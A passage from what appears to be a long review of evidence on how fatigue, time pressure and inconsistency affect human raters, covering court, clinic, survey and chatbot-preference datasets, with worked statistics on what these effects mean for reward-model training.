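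No participant in these experiments judged the output of an AI system, and the closest link to that task is the pace of work. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues spent three to five seconds on each pair, hardly longer than the three-second limit in Guo and colleagues' milder time-pressure condition. Many of those labels may therefore have come from people in something like the hurried mode, although they had no deadline. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes more time, and a rater who is paid by the pair has a reason to rush. Her choices may then become noisier, or she may favour the answer she read first. Which of these happens depends on the layout of the page and how much of it she reads, so it can't be determined from an experiment with pie charts.

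## Fatigue in experiments, courts, clinics and long surveys

An experimenter can hurry someone with a one-second deadline, but tiring someone out takes hours, so laboratory researchers have mostly studied short bursts of effort. The evidence about real working days comes largely from court and clinic records, where nobody assigned the cases at random. Long surveys, in which people answer one comparison after another, most resemble a rater's job. The evidence from these sources conflicts on whether fatigue changes choices at all.

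### Self-control in the laboratory

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, and they called the state of having used it up *ego depletion*. If they were right, a rater who forced herself to concentrate all morning would have less self-control left for labeling in the afternoon, and for any other task that required it.

*Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual test. Half the participants start with a task that takes self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The other half get an easy version in which word and ink match. Everyone then does a second task that needs self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

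Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their earlier meta-analysis of published studies found a medium-sized depletion effect (Cohen's d = 0.62). This means the average depleted person does worse than about 73 percent of people who aren't depleted. But small studies are more likely to be published if their results are positive. When other researchers corrected the same data for this, the effect nearly vanished, and *Cognitive Reserve?* notes that one correction method reversed its sign.

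Two large preregistered projects then tested the theory. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues reported an effect size of d = 0.04 across 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected to the depleting task. In the original version, people crossed out every letter "e" in a text until this became a habit, then had to resist it under more complicated rules. The replication used complicated rules without first building the habit, so participants may have had little to resist.

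In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported on 3,531 people tested in 36 laboratories, each using one of two procedures. They found an effect of d = 0.06, and their data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was a modest one. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was somewhat larger among people who reported feeling more tired.

That is strong evidence against a large carry-over from one short task to another, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a long shift, because the depleting tasks last minutes and are followed by a different task. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, accept that the ego depletion effect is probably close to zero, but point to separate research in which people get worse at a task the longer they do it. A rater can therefore get tired of rating even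 if people have no general store of self-control that gets used up.

### Parole hearings

The best-known evidence from real work is a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65 percent. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions tend to leave things as they are because it is easier. More random rulings would only move the rate toward 50 percent, so a drop to nearly zero would have to come from a change in bias or taste.

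The interpretation holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and usually left prisoners without a lawyer until last. Those prisoners won about 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer.

This ordering can produce a decline even if the judges never tire. If one in ten prisoners at the start of a session has no lawyer, and nine in ten at the end, the success rate falls from 33 to 17 percent. But with these averages the rate can't fall by more than 20 points, so differences in legal representation explain only part of the decline. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they accounted for representation.

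Andreas Glöckner found another possible cause in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who avoids starting long cases just before lunch will hear mostly short ones then, and most of those end in refusal. Glöckner's simulations showed that this alone could produce much of the decline.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) says the critics mainly argue that the effect was overestimated. It also mentions an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later studies of courts with conflicting results. Fatigue may well affect judges, but the original figures are not a reliable basis for estimating how much.

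### Antibiotics and the order of patients

Jeffrey Linder and colleagues published a similar finding about doctors in 2014. They examined about 22,000 visits for acute respiratory infections, many of which don't need antibiotics. The odds that a patient got a prescription were 26 percent higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. Writing a prescription is easier than explaining to a patient why she doesn't need one, so tired doctors might prescribe more often.

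Maier and colleagues tested this idea on several medicines, using 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian general practitioners. They expected tired doctors to prescribe more of the drugs that patients ask for and fewer of the preventive drugs that a doctor has to remember to suggest and argue for. After a doctor had seen 15 more patients, the odds of prescribing antibiotics were about 9 percent higher. The odds fell by about a fifth for statins, which lower cholesterol, and by a quarter for osteoporosis drugs. All three trends also appeared in records from a decade earlier.

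Opioid use stayed flat when fatigue should have raised it. Benzodiazepine sedatives even became slightly less common, though this didn't replicate. Maier and colleagues suggest that strict Australian rules had stopped opioids from being the easy choice. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Andersson and colleagues complain that this is common in research on decision fatigue, where it is seldom obvious in advance which way fatigue should push a decision, but easy to explain the result afterwards.

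The bigger difficulty is that *case mix*, the kinds of patient a doctor sees, may vary by hour. Patients with a sudden infection may take same-day appointments later in the day, while those with long-standing conditions may book ahead for the morning. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and other characteristics, but had no record of which visits were booked in advance.

A doctor whose prescribing habits stay the same all day can then appear to tire. Suppose he gives antibiotics to 40 percent of patients with an acute infection and 2 percent of everyone else, at any hour. If the share with an infection grows from 21 to 38 percent over the day, his overall rate climbs from 10 to about 16 percent. The raw rate in the Australian records rose by almost exactly this much, from 10 percent for the first patient of the day to 16.6 percent for the fortieth. The same shift in patients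 would also lower the rate for statins. Because the shares in this example are invented, it shows only that a moderate change in patients would be enough to produce the trend, not that case mix caused it.

This problem is less likely to affect Linder's result because all of his patients had respiratory infections, although sicker ones may still have come later. Fatigue also doesn't easily explain the Australian data, because antibiotic prescribing rose most steeply between the first five patients and the next five, when the doctors had hardly had time to tire.

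A learner that inferred a doctor's values from such records would face the same problem as the company whose rater judged safety pairs at the end of the day. It would need to know each patient's condition before attributing any change to the doctor.

### Nurses on overlapping shifts

Andersson and colleagues studied a setting that largely avoids confounding by case mix. Nurses on a Swedish medical advice line rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, on a five-point scale. Calls go to whichever nurse is free, in close to random order. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, so tired and fresh nurses take calls from the same pool of patients.

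The researchers first explored 203,100 older calls. They saw a pattern that looked like decision fatigue when they sorted the calls by time of day, but not when they compared nurses on overlapping shifts. They then registered a plan and applied it to 231,076 new calls handled by 174 nurses. The overlap contained 9,648 usable calls. During it, the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. A second comparison used 4,940 calls from busy stretches just before and just after a break.

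They tested two predictions. The first was that tired nurses would more often give the rating that they themselves most often give to a given type of call, such as chest pain. The second was that tired nurses would give higher ratings, because sending a patient to a doctor is safer than asking more questions. Neither happened, and in all four tests the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

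The first prediction comes from *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of finding out more against the effort it takes. The theory leads to a version of the Boltzmann rule with an extra term for the person's default. For two options, A and B,

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(r_A - r_B) + \ln\frac{d}{1-d}$$

where $d$ is how often she would pick A if she didn't look at the options at all. Fatigue makes looking more costly, which lowers β, so the default matters more.

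This blurs the line between scale and bias changes. Suppose the rater who values a careful answer 2 points more than a sloppy one would pick the sloppy, shorter one 70 percent of the time without looking. With β at 1 she picks the careful answer 76 percent of the time, but with β at 0.25 and the same default she picks it only 41 percent of the time. Under the plain Boltzmann rule, lowering β could never make her pick the sloppy answer more often than the careful one. A learner that included her default could explain both rates by a change in β alone, but if it left the default out, it would infer that she had come to prefer sloppy answers.

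The Swedish result is good evidence against such a drift towards defaults, at least among experienced nurses with regular breaks. But Andersson and colleagues designed the study to detect an odds ratio of about 1.5, so it is weaker evidence against an effect as small as the 1.09 for antibiotics in Australia. They also tested only for changes in the predicted direction. A nurse whose ratings became more random would match her usual rating less often, and under their plan this would have counted as evidence against fatigue. The study therefore can't rule out a pure scale change.

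### How to tell noise from a change in weights

Survey researchers have looked for scale changes directly. In a *discrete choice experiment*, people repeatedly choose between invented options, such as a fast toll road and a slow free one, and researchers fit the Boltzmann rule to their choices. The people, the questions and the formula resemble those in preference labelling. Since fatigue would make long surveys less useful, transport and environmental economists have studied it for three decades.

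They need a way to tell whether late answers are noisier or follow different weights. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the standard test in 1993. It turns the earlier point about proportional weights into a procedure:

1. Fit the choice model to the early answers alone and then to the late answers alone. Each fit has its own weights and its own *log-likelihood*, a measure of how well it predicts the answers.
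2. Fit one model to both sets together. The weights must be the same for early and late answers, but β for the late answers can be any multiple of β for the early ones.
3. Calculate how much worse the joint model fits:

$$LR = -2\left[\,LL_{\text{joint}} - (LL_{\text{early}} + LL_{\text{late}})\,\right]$$

4. Compare the result with the threshold from a chi-square distribution. If it is higher, a change in β can't explain the difference. If it is lower, the same weights may apply throughout, and the multiple from step 2 estimates how much β changed. Fixing that multiple at 1 and fitting again shows whether the change in β is itself larger than chance.

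Rolfe, Bennett and Louviere applied the test in *What information do the error terms hide in Choice Modelling* to a survey in which 200 people in Brisbane made nine choices about which rainforests to protect. For the first and second choices, the separate log-likelihoods add up to −656.59 and the joint one is −660.98, so the test statistic is 8.79, well under the threshold of 19.68. The best multiple was 0.94, so β was about 6 percent lower in the second choice than in the first. All the other choices also passed when compared with the fifth, with β between 83 and 106 percent of its value in the fifth.

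A second rainforest survey, with 105 people, failed the test. Rolfe and colleagues suspect this was partly because the trade-offs were not evenly spread over the early, middle and late parts of the survey. This is another case-mix problem, which researchers can avoid by giving each person the questions in a different random order.

Economists describe a failed test as a change in taste. But the test only separates scale changes from all other changes, so a change in bias, such as the rater becoming reluctant to read, would also make it fail.

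### Sixteen questions in a row

Many researchers kept their surveys short because of a single 1994 study, in which Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly gave people up to 16 choices between two options and found that β fell significantly as they made more choices. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) re-examined the issue in *Not bored yet*, using five travel surveys from four countries, with 8 to 16 choices per person in random order. They let β differ from one choice to the next. The table gives their estimates for some of the samples, with β in the first choice set to 1.

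| Survey | People | Choices each | β in second choice | β in last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.19 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | 8 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
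| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

Many of these differences could be due to chance, but β mostly rises, and it should fall if people were tiring. Hess and colleagues conclude that people were learning the task. Their review of earlier work found several studies in which choices grew more consistent over the first six to ten questions and less consistent later. They suggest that Bradley and Daly's participants may have got bored because the same few options kept reappearing in new pairs.

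The Danish non-commuters are the exception. In their first choice, they picked the option on the left so often that travel time had no detectable influence. Such answers are easy to predict, so the model assigned them a high β, which then seemed to fall sharply when people started to read both options. A company that took predictability as a sign of care would have trusted the first answers over the later, more careful ones.

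Allowing β to vary hardly affected what Hess and colleagues inferred about people's values. For example, the value that Danish commuters put on an hour of travel went from 55.5 to 53.4 kroner, a difference well within the margin of error. Random order probably helps explain this. The value of an hour is the ratio of two weights, and if time and cost come up equally often in every part of the survey, noise weakens both weights by a similar proportion. For the rater who judged helpfulness in the morning and safety in the evening, noise weakened one weight much more than the other. Shuffling the topics over her day would have been an easy way to prevent most of the ten-to-one error.

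β doesn't explain all the changes, however. In eight of the nine samples, the model fitted significantly better when the weights themselves could differ from one choice to the next. Most of these changes had no clear direction, though the habit of picking the left option faded steadily in Denmark, and in the rail survey people became more sensitive to time, cost and safety.

How much learning or fatigue researchers find also depends on how they model differences between people. In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) used a survey about the management of Polish forests. They found that the apparent effects of question order changed in size once the model allowed people to differ in their tastes and in how noisy their choices were. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that the problem is worse when researchers analyse too few choices per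 person. Similarly, in Atlanta samples 2 and 3, β rose significantly in the simple model, but once the model let tastes differ between people, allowing β to vary no longer improved the fit significantly. It is therefore more certain that β did not fall than that it rose.

### Who learns and who tires

An average over everyone could hide a minority who tire badly. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) looked for such a minority among 624 people in Ireland, who each made 16 choices about paying to save rare fish in a lake. Its model groups people by when their answers change and whether the change is in the weights or in β. Nobody's group is known for certain, so the model estimates the share of people in each.

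| When the answers differ from the middle of the survey | Weights change | β changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early only ("learning") | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Late only ("fatigue") | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Both early and late | 11.1% | 9.4% |

The remaining 66 percent were stable throughout. When Campbell and colleagues moved the boundaries between early, middle and late, the stable share generally stayed between 60 and 70 percent. Less than 2 percent of the sample changed only at the end, the pattern expected if people simply start out fine and then tire.

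"Learning" and "fatigue" in this model are names for periods of the survey, and the estimates don't always match the names. In a simpler model that treated everyone alike, the estimated β was about 12 percent lower in the last four choices than in the middle four, as one would expect if people were tiring. In the model with groups, the people whose β changed were much more consistent early on than in the middle. They also appeared more consistent in their late choices than in the middle, but that estimate was too uncertain to rely on.

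The people whose weights changed late are more interesting for reward learning. Their weight on price grew to roughly 60 times its mid-survey value, and their weight on saving fish was no longer distinguishable from zero. They had probably begun to choose mainly by price because it was the quickest thing to compare, which is a bias change. It seems unlikely that they stopped caring about the fish between the twelfth question and the thirteenth. Campbell and colleagues also suspect that some people changed how they processed the options, but could not confirm it.

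Accounting for these groups changed the estimates more than the adjustments did in the travel surveys. The typical estimate of what a person would pay to save one species rose from about €25 to about €40. But much of this depends on the statistical model, and some of the groups are small. The group whose weights changed both early and late had seventy people, which is a small sample for estimating several new weights.

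### What a company should expect from its raters

There is stronger evidence for changes at the start of a session than for changes at the end. In the surveys, people's first answers were often noisier, or followed the position of the options on the page. The company could deal with much of this by starting with practice pairs and discarding the answers, which Giles and Chan also recommended for people who are still learning a task.

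There is little evidence so far that fatigue lowers β by much. The 12 percent fall in the simpler Irish model would lower the rater's accuracy from 88 to 85 percent when one answer is 2 points better, a smaller effect than the seven-second limit had in Kirchler's experiments. But a rater may judge hundreds of pairs, while most of these surveys ended after 16 questions and none of the studies had people answer comparisons for a whole working day. In the longest experiment that Rolfe and colleagues describe, with up to 96 questions, choices seemed to grow more consistent for the first 36 and less consistent after about 50, though the differences were not statistically significant.

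Where choices do change late in a session, the change more often seems to be a bias than extra noise. Some people in the Irish survey appear to have started choosing on price alone, and doctors' prescribing shifts towards whatever is easier for them, though fatigue may play no part in that. The longer runs of identical labels among the three text annotators also fit this pattern. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for a deadline's effect on framing, and the best-controlled study, of the Swedish nurses, found no drift towards easy answers. But a company that accounts for tired raters only by assuming a lower β is assuming that fatigue adds noise, which is the effect with the least evidence.

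## Inconsistent ratings in data used to train language models

The long surveys asked about toll roads and rainforests rather than chatbot answers. People who rate chatbot answers seldom see the same answer twice, so most preference datasets can't be used to check whether a rater would repeat her judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found two public datasets that allow a partial check, and concluded that ratings often don't reflect genuine preferences. Some people in these datasets did give very different scores to the same or similar content. But some of the paper's headline figures overstate how often this happened, and we can't tell from the data why it did.

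### Similar prompts in two datasets

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. A participant writes an opening prompt, gets up to four answers from different models, and rates each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the interface records as a score out of 100. The conversation then continues with the top-rated model, which gives two answers at each later turn. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people each to score the same 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Each person saw the requests in a different random order, and the median session took 65 minutes.

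Ghafouri and colleagues used software to measure how similar two prompts are in meaning, with 1 for identical prompts. They looked for pairs of prompts from the same rater with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, which never repeats a prompt. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) in PluriHarms.

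The 35.7 percent inconsistency rate for PluriHarms includes many sensible judgements. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. In a later analysis, they count a rater as consistent if she scores the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which happened 106 times. (Their main text defines this test differently, but only the definition in the appendix fits the numbers.) The 15-point rule behind the original rate treats the same 106 cases as inconsistent, and counting them as consistent lowers the rate to about 20 percent.

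In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have given different scores because one answer was better. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold has 43,933 pairs instead of 683, which is hard to reconcile. In this larger pool, 54.9 percent of pairs are inconsistent, and the rate stays between 54 and 55 percent whether the threshold is 0.6 or 1, so it has little to do with how similar the prompts are. Based on PRISM's design, I think the pool contains many pairs of different answers to one prompt, which participants were supposed to tell apart.

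### Identical answers with different scores

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent cases in which one person had rated the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. In the 44 cases that remained, the ratings differed by an average of 35 points. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four kinds. In 25 cases (57 percent), such as the greeting, they judged that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content. They called these ratings *non-attitudes*, a survey research term for answers that people give without holding an opinion. In 14 cases (32 percent), there was more than one reasonable way to judge the answer. When a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, the same person scored the answer 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed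 balanced the first time and evasive the second. They called these *constructed preferences*, because the rater seems to decide on the spot from whatever stands out. Four cases looked like careless reading, such as a score of 91 for an answer that only repeated the prompt. They attributed the last case to a real but unsettled opinion.

A non-attitude corresponds to a reward gap of about zero, so only noise separates the ratings. A constructed preference is closer to a change in bias. The shares describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so the 57 percent does not estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues had examined a different set of 44 cases, not selected for disagreement, in which two or more models gave identical answers to a participant's prompt. The participant's scores for these identical answers differed by a median of 1 point and an average of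 5.8. When different people rated the same answer to the same prompt, their scores spread over 35 points on average.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues used the content of each case to decide its category, by asking whether anyone could have a preference about it, and then took the close match between content and category as support for their scheme. For example, all 18 cases of small talk were classified as non-attitudes.

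They describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, which is doubtful for many of them. From the second turn of a PRISM conversation onward, one model supplies both answers, which can be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a user thanks the model for its advice and the model replies with a remark about investing. Two separate conversations are unlikely to produce the same reply to the same thanks, so the rater probably saw both copies side by side, with no time for her mode of reasoning to change.

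The interface may have created such gaps. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that participants choose one answer at each turn, and that they rate the chosen answers 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. Someone choosing between two identical answers might well rate the chosen one higher. This can't fully explain the greeting with three scores, because a later turn has only two answers.

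### The same request in other words

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs express what Ghafouri and colleagues consider the same request in different words, so they can be used to test the effect of framing. Across these three pairs, 16.7 percent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Differed by more than 30 points |
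|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large swings were about equally common for the app and the reactor. The reactor wordings moved raters mostly in one direction, as the frames did in the laboratory experiments. The app wordings moved some raters a long way but hardly changed the average. If a company averaged over many raters, the app swings would do little harm, but its reward model would learn the 15-point difference between the reactor wordings.

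Nobody rated the same wording twice, so we can't tell how many raters would have changed their scores by 30 points on rereading identical words. The wordings may not be equivalent either. Only one of the two app prompts specifies that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses. In a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a similar reassurance as a reason to expect a lower harm score. They list as a limitation that a single researcher made these judgements. They also ran a follow-up survey with two reworded pairs, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13 percent) changed a score by 15 points or more.

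### Removing inconsistent raters

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. They define inconsistency differently for this claim:

1. Three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm. Only the theme labels on which all three agree count.
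2. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculate the variance of her scores within the theme.
3. They divide this by the variance they would expect from the same number of her scores picked at random:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random group of her scores}}$$

Raters with a ratio below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive and that their errors therefore don't cancel out.

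A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a rater is inconsistent, though. PluriHarms is designed to range from harmless requests to dangerous ones. A rater who judges each request by its danger, whatever the theme, can give widely varying scores within a theme and get a ratio near 1. A rater who gives every privacy request a 70 will look perfectly consistent on privacy.

Harsh raters can also get a low ratio because their scores reach the top of the scale. In an invented example, two raters agree on how requests compare, but one scores everything 40 points higher, up to the limit of 100. Three themes each contain serious requests that the milder rater scores 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a fourth contains requests she scores 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Her average ratio is 0.36. The harsher rater gives most of the serious requests 100, so her scores within those themes hardly vary, and her average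 ratio is 0.22. The effect would go the other way if most themes were mild. But the limit of the scale could produce part of the reported link even if harsh raters were no more consistent than mild ones.

The 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of two separate results. To imitate a company that gets few labels per item, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the half with low ratios, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the half with high ratios. The two add up to 28, or 18.7 percent, but filtering out the less consistent half changed only 17 verdicts, or 11 percent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. It would make the verdicts harsher overall, and a low ratio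 is not evidence that the harsher verdicts are right.

Neither dataset records how tired, hurried or upset people were, so we can't tell from the data why their ratings were unstable. Age, education, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted a rater's ratio. Either passing moods or random noise would produce this result. Inattention probably isn't the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed attention checks, and the others gave average ratings of 92 to plainly harmful test requests and 7 to plainly harmless ones.

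### How often a steady rater contradicts herself

Some inconsistency is no evidence of changing modes, because the Boltzmann rule predicts it even when β stays fixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their first choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If a rater picks the answer she values more with probability $p$ on each occasion, she repeats her choice with probability

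$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 68 percent when $p$ is 80 percent. A rater with a constant β who picks the better answer four times out of five would therefore contradict herself exactly this often. The choices that people had first marked as slight preferences were less stable than the clear ones, which the rule also predicts. To find a mode, one needs more inconsistency than this, or inconsistency that follows something like the time of day.

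Estimates of the error in whole datasets don't show why ratings are inconsistent. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a program on five common datasets to flag suspicious labels. It flagged 1.4 percent of the labels in one dataset and 47.8 percent in another. They mention fatigue as a possible cause but did not measure it, and a rate near 50 percent may mean only that the program couldn't predict what people liked.

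### Session length, order and interface

Few studies have directly tested how working conditions affect preference labels. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people rated 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and the researchers tracked the time per pair to look for fatigue. Each person's median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, or roughly two to seven hours of work in total. The researchers kept the fastest person's ratings partly because that person's pace stayed steady. This suggests that the person didn't start to rush, but it's weak evidence that they were equally careful throughout.

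*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three ways of recording a preference: a plain choice, a five-point scale and a more elaborate format based on fuzzy sets. The fuzzy format took 38 seconds per example, compared with 45 for the plain choice, and quality reportedly declined less over long sessions. But a different group of five people used each format, so the differences may come from the people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) has a more promising design for studying interfaces. It converted 200 PRISM answers to speech and collected matched comparisons of text and audio, so the medium changed but the words did not.

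Order effects in these ratings remain largely untested. Ghafouri and colleagues define a measure of whether a rater keeps the same preference when the two answers swap places, but their experiments cover only repeated content and wording. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) includes mood and fatigue, but only as settings in a simulation of two working days.

### Three annotators whose agreement fell

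*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the sentiment study that found longer runs of identical labels, recorded the time of every label. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Tweet length and labelling speed made almost no difference to agreement. The students got faster early on, while agreement stayed high, and agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

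Timing mattered far more. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98. When more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65. The researchers suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases in similar ways, which would mean they shared a mode of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the students, who couldn't see each other's labels, may have been sitting together and talking. For 901 tweets to get all three labels within a minute, they must have worked through long stretches of the list at nearly the same time.

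The longer runs are ambiguous too. If someone labels tweets carefully and they arrive in random order, the average run depends only on the mix of labels:

$$\text{average run} = \frac{1}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of label $i$. The final dataset is about 15 percent positive, 42 percent negative and 43 percent neutral, which gives an average run of 1.62. A batch with 5, 52 and 43 percent would give 1.84. The rise in the students' average run, to between 1.7 and 1.9, could therefore come partly from a change in the tweets. The later batches also coincided with university deadlines and took longer to finish, so fatigue, pressure and the passage of time are hard to separate. And with three students labelling sentiment, the study is at best a hint about people comparing chatbot answers.

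### Raters who shift together

If the students changed, they changed apart, and their falling agreement gave them away. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider what would happen if raters changed together. Many raters work for the same few contractors, with similar schedules, pay and exposure to distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain makes raters favour answers that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally. Suppose a share $f$ of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of picking the comforting answer from $p_0$ to $p_0 + \delta$. The pooled rate is then

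$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

Reward model training pools labels from strained and unstrained raters, as in the earlier calculations. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall rate of choosing it rises from 50 to 53 percent. The reward model then scores the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the alternative.

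Chatbot training can enlarge this advantage. Training that fully optimizes its objective multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$, where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. All these values are illustrative, since nobody has measured $f$ or δ.

The bias can occur even if raters don't influence one another. Correlation between raters is a separate problem because it makes a sample less informative than an independent sample of the same size. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

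Companies often check labels by measuring how often raters agree, but the agreement rate can stay the same when raters' preferences shift together. Suppose 30 percent of rested raters prefer the comforting answer, and 70 percent of strained raters do. Two rested raters agree 58 percent of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), and so do two strained raters, even though the majority preference has reversed. Testing against held-back labels from the same strained raters doesn't reveal the shift either, just as it didn't reveal the wrong safety weight in the earlier example.

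Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The first is that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort grows with her total exposure to distressing content. The other four concern the finished chatbots:

- Chatbots trained on strained raters' labels should be most effusive on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and close to normal on factual questions.
- Chatbots trained with different groups of raters should differ most on emotional prompts.
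- On distress prompts, the affected chatbots should spend more of their answers validating feelings and less on suggesting what to do.
- When a prompt is on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, they should refuse less often.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. A company could produce the other four predicted patterns on purpose by designing a warm chatbot.

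The hypothesis has not yet been tested with data from raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of strain mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and acknowledge that there is little evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. Their planned pilot study would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3, to check whether their measures of comforting language work. The pilot can't test how strain affects people, and some of the preference ratings used to train Tulu 3 came from another AI system, GPT-4o.

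## Models that infer changes of mode from recorded behaviour

When nobody has recorded a rater's state, as in PRISM and PluriHarms, a *latent-state model* tries to infer it from her choices. The model assumes that the rater is always in one of a few modes, that each mode has its own choice rule, and that modes tend to last. It estimates which mode she was in for each choice. Without the assumption that modes last, two modes could again make almost any reward function fit her labels.

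### A model with two modes

The rater whose β is 2 when she is alert and 0.2 when she is tired has the same reward function in both modes. A latent-state model of her has three parts.

1. A choice rule for each mode, here the Bradley-Terry model with that mode's β.
2. A chance of switching. Suppose that after each pair she has a 5 percent chance of moving to the other mode. A mode then lasts 1/0.05, or 20 pairs, on average.
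3. A starting belief. Suppose the learner is 90 percent sure that she is alert.

Now she compares two answers, one of which is better by 3 points, and picks the worse one. An alert rater would do this 0.25 percent of the time and a tired one 35 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{alert} \mid \text{mistake}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0025}{0.9 \times 0.0025 + 0.1 \times 0.354} \approx 0.06$$

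So one surprising choice takes the learner from 90 percent sure that she is alert to 94 percent sure that she is tired. Before the next pair, the learner allows for a switch, which makes the chance that she is alert 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94, or about 10 percent.

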